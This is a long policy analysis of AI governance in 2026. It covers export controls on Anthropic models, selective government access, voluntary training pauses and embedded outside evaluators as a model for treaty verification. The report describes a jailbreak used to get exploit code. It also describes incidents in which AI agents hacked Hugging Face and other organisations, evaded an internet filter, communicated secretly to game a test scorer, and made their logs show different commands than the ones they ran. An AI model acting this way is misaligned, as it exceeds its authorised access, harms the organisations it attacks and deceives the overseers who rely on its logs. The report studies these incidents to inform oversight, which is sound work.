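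Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, as Anthropic complained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do them too. If so, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

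But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government described the matter differently. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports the administration's view that the company did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

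On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he sent a letter dropping the licence requirement for both models (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The restriction formally lasted 18 days, but it lasted longer for foreign partners using Mythos 5. Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the order ended.

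Anthropic and Lutnick also gave different reasons for lifting it. Anthropic pointed to a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other governments could adopt a standard for filters, but hardly one based on US interests.

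### Was the order lawful?

Commerce's main difficulty was showing that using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's code or trained parameters. Commerce's own export bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it doesn't have that power yet.

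Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories collect huge numbers of a model's answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of this. However, the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempt compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The cited regulation on military intelligence also fits the order poorly, because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered users from every foreign country.

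An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later without conceding that it had lacked the power to impose it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily. For a foreign government, the legal doubts may matter less than how quickly such an order takes effect. A bank that relies on the model to protect its systems would lose access the same day, and a court could take months to overturn the order.

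### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had faced the same pressure. In late June, it limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called this a short-term step.

OpenAI separated access to GPT-6 Astra's general abilities from access to its most dangerous ones. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access to less restricted versions through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had made a similar division in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This approach costs a company far less revenue than withholding a model from the public entirely, as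 Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, and governments can still ask for access to the less restricted versions.

The greater difference was how long Europe waited. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had access to Astra within about a week of its release.

| Recipient | Model | Announced or released | Access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
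| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | 7 April | April | Under a month |
| Japanese government and some banks | Mythos Preview | 7 April | 2 June | 8 weeks |
| ENISA | Mythos, from the announcement of the Preview to tests of Mythos 5 | 7 April | September | 5 months |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | September | About a week |

Meanwhile, on 2 August, the Commission had gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models. It had said in May that it would use that power to get access to Mythos if necessary. Both companies gave ENISA access only after 2 August, and the Commission hasn't said whether the threat made a difference. The threat can't fully explain their decisions, since OpenAI had already offered the EU its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May. The Next Web points out that nobody has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing. If it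 is a version that refuses most attack requests, the agency would learn about the safeguards but much less about how dangerous the model is without them.

### What a company can ask in return

Anthropic's published condition for the 150 organisations it added in June was only that each meet its security requirements. A company could ask for more. It could give a country's testing institute a model on condition that the institute shares its results with others, or it could favour governments that have joined a common agreement. Trade restrictions similarly encouraged countries to join the ozone treaty.

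But a government will make concessions only for what it can't get elsewhere, and in this case an alternative appeared in about five weeks. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI made its offer to the Commission in May, while Anthropic's talks were stuck. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who made the offer for OpenAI, said that companies like his shouldn't be the only judges of cyber safety. OpenAI also had a good opportunity to win over officials whom Anthropic had annoyed. GPT-5.5 may not have been as good as Mythos, but the AI Security Institute found that both substantially exceeded its forecast of how fast cyber abilities would grow.

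Open-weight models reduce the leverage more slowly but more completely, because no company can refuse anyone access to them. In July the British institute estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counted from 7 April, that lag implies that a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November. ENISA began its tests in the middle of that period, so it had lost much of the early warning by the time it could confirm the danger for itself. In June Anthropic predicted a slightly longer lead for itself, saying that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. OpenAI claimed to have overtaken it by September.

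A company that stays near the front renews this leverage every few months, when it has another model to offer, and a government that quarrels with it risks losing access to the next one. But if the company is slow to share, each release also gives those left waiting another reason to look for alternatives. The French bank BNP Paribas is already working with Mistral on a European one, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

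A company also can't promise access that its home government may withdraw. After the June order, a foreign minister bargaining with Anthropic would have to ask whether the US government had agreed to the deal. When the order ended, Anthropic committed to give US officials expanded access to important models before release, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. Some of these commitments continued earlier work. Even so, the concessions Anthropic made after the 18-day restriction were larger than any it is known to have won from a government by offering access.

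### Shared knowledge or two classes of state

Some of the benefits of selective access reach those who don't have it. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, every user who installs the update is safer, in any country. The British institute's test results are also public, so the 28 countries at Bletchley didn't each need access to Mythos to learn that it could capture a poorly defended network. Testing is therefore close to a best-shot good, like safety research.

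Other benefits go only to those with access to the model. Updates to other companies' software don't fix a bank's own software, which is why the Indian payment firms wanted to run the model themselves. A published summary also leaves out details that officials need to defend a particular power grid, and a government that has only the summary can't repeat the test to check the findings. The think tank CEPS (2026) wrote that an EU that must ask permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure is only waiting its turn, and that the June shutdown showed Washington could cut off access overnight.

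Anthropic had itself argued in an April announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. That position is hard to reconcile with sharing such a model with China.

It is harder to agree on the facts when only some parties have access to a model. In June, Anthropic and the US government could not agree on whether one jailbreak mattered, even though both had access. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is for others to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale could be useful in an international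 agreement, but governments outside the United States would have more reason to trust it if their own institutes could check the scores.

In October Anthropic replaced the invitation list with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). That is fairer to companies, but it doesn't settle which governments may test a model before release. IAPP reports that Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, says a new European action plan contains a blueprint for organising access to models. The international network of AI safety institutes could go further and agree with developers that qualified members receive a model at the same time, under the same security rules. The US government would also have to agree, because another order like the one in June would override anything a company had promised to foreign institutes.

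## Unilateral pauses and whether rivals match them

A company can slow its own work without anyone's permission, even though the US government can override its promise to share a model. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and shelved a new model. Anthropic suspended some risky training that summer and later postponed its next model. Leaders of rival companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but there is no public evidence that any of them delayed a model because a competitor had.

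### The pauses that followed incidents

In July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other companies' systems during security tests.

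On 18 August Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the hack. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause covered only reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

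On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier simulated settings in which its models practise. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing the pause, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026).

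Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Other governments have the same problem with these pauses, because they learned of both from company announcements after the pauses had begun and had no way to check what had stopped.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. It made resuming conditional on additional safeguards rather than setting a date.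 The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

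Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). By mid-November another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, led Artificial Analysis's index, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it. So OpenAI's two closest rivals kept releasing models after it held one back. That doesn't prove they were exploiting OpenAI's restraint, since Google must have had Argon nearly ready before 28 September.

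Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. On his account, a company can hold back a model when it sees a problem, without needing an agreement with its rivals.

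### What the companies said to one another

In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal by employees of the leading AI companies, called for tools to slow the whole field. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, two companies had stopped some of their work, though only briefly and after their own models had broken into other people's systems. John Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

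Amodei (2026) turned the request into a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He did so because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

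Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he argues that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. He considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps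 through a global standards body, is harder. The hardest is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to Cold War caps on missiles.

Rivals replied to Amodei's essay within days. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said AI development needed to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly supported the ability to slow down before the essay, according to Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who commented on the employees' letter in July.

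OpenAI also put off its IPO for the year while it worked on safety, ABC News reports. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November and raised $81 billion.

Competition law may explain part of the gap between talk and action. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint delay could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can lawfully pause alone. The approach that worked best in the two-developer example, a promise to stay paused only while rivals do the same, is closer to an agreement between competitors.

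### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said no incident had forced the delay. The delay's stated purpose was to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

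La Nación reports that Anthropic also set itself an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a new model, its staff may not use that model for research into the next one's capabilities. The rule is meant to stop the cycle of AI building better AI from speeding up without people watching. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

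News reports differ on how far the delay extends. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but the passage that StanislavKrym quotes mentions only pretraining. The difference is important to a rival because a company that stops releases loses sales immediately, whereas customers notice a delay in pretraining only months later, when the resulting model is late.

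Outsiders can't easily tell how much work Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but in the scenario Archimedes raised, Anthropic could truthfully report a delay that fell at a convenient time.

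Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, which suggests that investors did not expect it to hurt the company. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for eleven days. The reassignment of staff is stronger evidence that Anthropic did give something up, since those people would otherwise be making its models more capable.

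Holden Karnofsky doubted that a safety policy would significantly slow a leading company, and so far he has been right. OpenAI acted after incidents and a poor test result. Amodei attributed the November delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently decided to require, not to a threshold in its published policy.

### What a delay does to a lead

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose that a company is 12 weeks, or 84 days, ahead of its closest rival. If it stops for *d* days and the rival stops for *r* days, its remaining lead is

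84 − (*d* − *r*).

The next table assumes that nobody else waits, so *r* is zero. Its last column uses a six-month lead, the low end of the range Amodei gives for the gap between American and Chinese models. The 60-day and 90-day rows come from his proposal for a legal waiting period, described below.

| Wait | Share of a 12-week lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17% | 8% |
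| Six weeks | 50% | 23% |
| 60 days | 71% | 33% |
| 90 days | 107% | 49% |

A company with a 12-week lead that waits 90 days would end up six days behind a rival that doesn't wait. If the rival also waited 90 days, the company would keep its whole lead. With several close rivals, the remaining lead depends on the one that waits least, so a promise from all but one of them gives the leader little protection.

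The figures are too high for some pauses, because a company that stops one kind of work can continue with the rest. Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, restricts only research on a model's successors. The figures may be too low in other respects. Epoch AI found that a model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, and a six-week delay would use up 86% of that lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stops entirely for six weeks gives up about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks the year before.

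Six weeks is also only about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei, in September, thought safety researchers could use.

His November essay therefore asks for legislation. He wants developers to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it. Independent testers would examine models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a model from immediately building its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also stop the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safeguards had not kept up.

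A law of this kind would make every developer in the United States wait the same length of time, so the order among them would stay roughly the same. But it wouldn't bind developers in China. If American companies trained two such models a year and waited 90 days each time, a six-month lead would disappear in about a year, assuming Chinese companies kept their pace and American ones made no progress while they waited. Amodei believes slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, and he wants to keep limits on chip exports to China. His claim is plausible for a single wait, but for repeated waits it depends on whether those limits slow Chinese developers by a similar amount or whether China agrees to wait too.

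Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The answer matters to governments because a treaty could remove Amodei's objection if he objects only to stopping alone. If he opposes even a pause by everyone because he thinks AI's benefits outweigh its dangers, Anthropic would support an agreement on the speed of development but oppose one that halted it.

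### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A week before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed a way to measure when companies should stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (usually a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better.

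Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

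He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

This measure has one clear advantage over limits on computing power, which gradually lose their effect as companies find ways to get better models from the same hardware. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus.

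But governments would find perplexity much harder to check than chips. Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, which its competitors don't have, and a model's score depends on the text used to test it. He also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. His proposal allows for other measurements, which an agreement would need.

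Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

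OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that the proposal doesn't mention legislation or a role for the US government, whereas Amodei does. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had accepted Pachocki's plan.

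The proposal doesn't yet require anybody to stop, because it doesn't give a number. Still, OpenAI gave something up by publishing its perplexity scores, which show competitors how its pretraining is going. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

### Did anyone match anyone?

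Companies have clearly matched each other's public statements. Altman and Musk endorsed slowing down within days of Amodei's September essay, and by the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed limits on capability. Companies have also matched some of each other's conduct, mainly on inspection and disclosure, but it is hard to find examples of them matching each other in slowing down.

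| Pause | Reason | What stopped | Length | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic disclosed its own pause, then released Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably its own models' break-ins | Riskier training settings and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
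| OpenAI, September | An agent evaded internet controls | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date set | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Public release | Planned October release dropped | Google and Anthropic released new models |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard, by its own account | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

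The two summer pauses look most like matching because they came close together, but each company had reason enough to stop, having recently discovered that its own models had hacked somebody. The November delay is a better test, since Anthropic says no incident prompted it. OpenAI responded that day with a proposal and a reminder of its September pause but no new delay, though a few hours is hardly enough time to reschedule a training run.

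Anthropic's delay may itself have matched a slowdown at OpenAI. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had already slowed it by about six weeks. If so, *r* in the lead-time formula would be close to *d*, and Anthropic could wait without falling behind. That would make its delay less of a sacrifice, but would also suggest that one company can slow down more easily once another has, even if the other had no choice.

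It is no easier to show that rivals offset a pause by speeding up or cutting their safety work. Rivals kept releasing models during OpenAI's pauses, but most of those models were probably already in preparation. Showing that a competitor responded this way would require its training schedule from before the pause, and companies don't publish those. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that is catching up goes at full speed even when both firms are cooperating, so continued releases are consistent with both cooperation and offsetting.

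A rival can easily appear to match a company's pauses by chance. Suppose one company pauses four times, and each time its rival has a one-in-three chance of pausing in the following weeks because of its own problems. The probability that the rival appears to follow at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, even if it pays no attention to the first company. There were five pauses in about five months, and four developers disclosed break-ins by their models between July and September, so nobody can separate imitation from shared causes. The employees' letter is another shared cause, because it put similar pressure on several companies at once.

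For now, governments have no good reason to expect one company's pause to spread to others, or to give up on a binding rule because companies say they agree. January should bring better evidence, because Anthropic must then decide whether to start pretraining or extend the delay, and its rivals will have had six weeks to respond. If a rival postpones a training run without having had an incident of its own, that will be the first clear case of one company matching another's pause in practice.

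## Outside inspectors in one company as a trial of treaty verification

Rivals and foreign governments mostly have to take Anthropic's word that it won't start pretraining its next model before January. An international limit on AI development would raise the same problem on a larger scale. A party can gain by breaking its promise if nobody notices for long enough, so the others need a way to detect violations quickly.

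Somebody has to work out which records inspectors need, how to stop inspectors from carrying secrets to a competitor, and how much they may publish. The first company to admit inspectors suffers from most of the mistakes, and later ones can copy its contract, but the first company can also design the method to suit itself. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. In 1964, four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the United States let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect a commercial power reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, so the agency could practise on a large working plant.

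### The terms at Anthropic

In September, Amodei committed to having embedded evaluators check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge models' alignment during training. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Until recently, outside testers often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor while still in internal use. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot test by questioning the model.

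Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

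METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR is therefore accountable to its readers, and no regulator has to act on its findings.

METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* explains. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

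Anthropic seems to have conceded some of these rights late. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Three days later, its talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

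Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, and Faculty will find it hard to show that it meets this standard.

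### What OpenAI has carried out

Altman promised employee-like access in September too. OpenAI had already tried a small version that summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes tight restrictions. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

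On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the tasks:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower study than it had proposed.
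- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. That improves on the summer pilot. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

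By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that evaluators had OpenAI's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion.

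thezvi's most important objection, as far as treaties are concerned, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei put that job first, and it is also what a treaty inspector would be there to do. OpenAI has matched the idea of admitting outsiders and has chosen credible ones, but it hasn't matched the access METR has at Anthropic. thezvi doesn't think Anthropic has kept the full promise either, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

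### Six days inside OpenAI

Apollo hasn't reported yet, so the best evidence of what outsiders can find comes from the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand, such as what the agents were trying to do and whether they hid it.

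The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many had unknowingly received impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and seemed less interested in stealing the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

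At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when a state declares its materials, because they can check the declared materials but a violation may involve materials the state left out. In this case, the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that had written them, which gave them a second record to compare with the transcripts.

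Even the transcripts weren't fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents ran one command while making the log show another. The investigators found only small tests of this kind, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. An inspector who relies on a company's logs may therefore have to allow for tampering by the AI as well as by the company.

The amount of material was another obstacle, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 4 million, or about 3 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours for one transcript and about 130 working years for all of them. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents on the message board had also run on. Treaty inspectors would need analysis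 tools that the inspected party doesn't control.

The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems directly. The agreed scope excluded events after 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had said in July that a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months.

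OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators said they had noted every redaction that removed information important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators have, and a law requiring it after serious incidents.

The report appeared 44 days after the last major attack on Hugging Face, well within the response time of nearly seven months in the *Agreements Have a Clock* model of a pause between two countries. But the attack had already become public and OpenAI had invited the investigators in, whereas a state that was cheating would neither disclose its violation nor invite inspectors.

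### The comparison with banks

Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent for outside inspectors. Large American banks have government examiners working inside them because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the legal differences are large.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
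| Basis of access | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement for four months | Law |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI considers unfeasible to share | Very little |
| Who gets the findings | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The regulator, mostly in confidence |
| Power to order changes | None | None | The regulator can order them and impose fines |

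American banks pay for much of their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory. An inspector's independence therefore depends less on who pays than on whether the payer can stop paying when it dislikes a report. An AI company can't cut salaries at METR, an outside evaluator, but it can decline to invite METR back.

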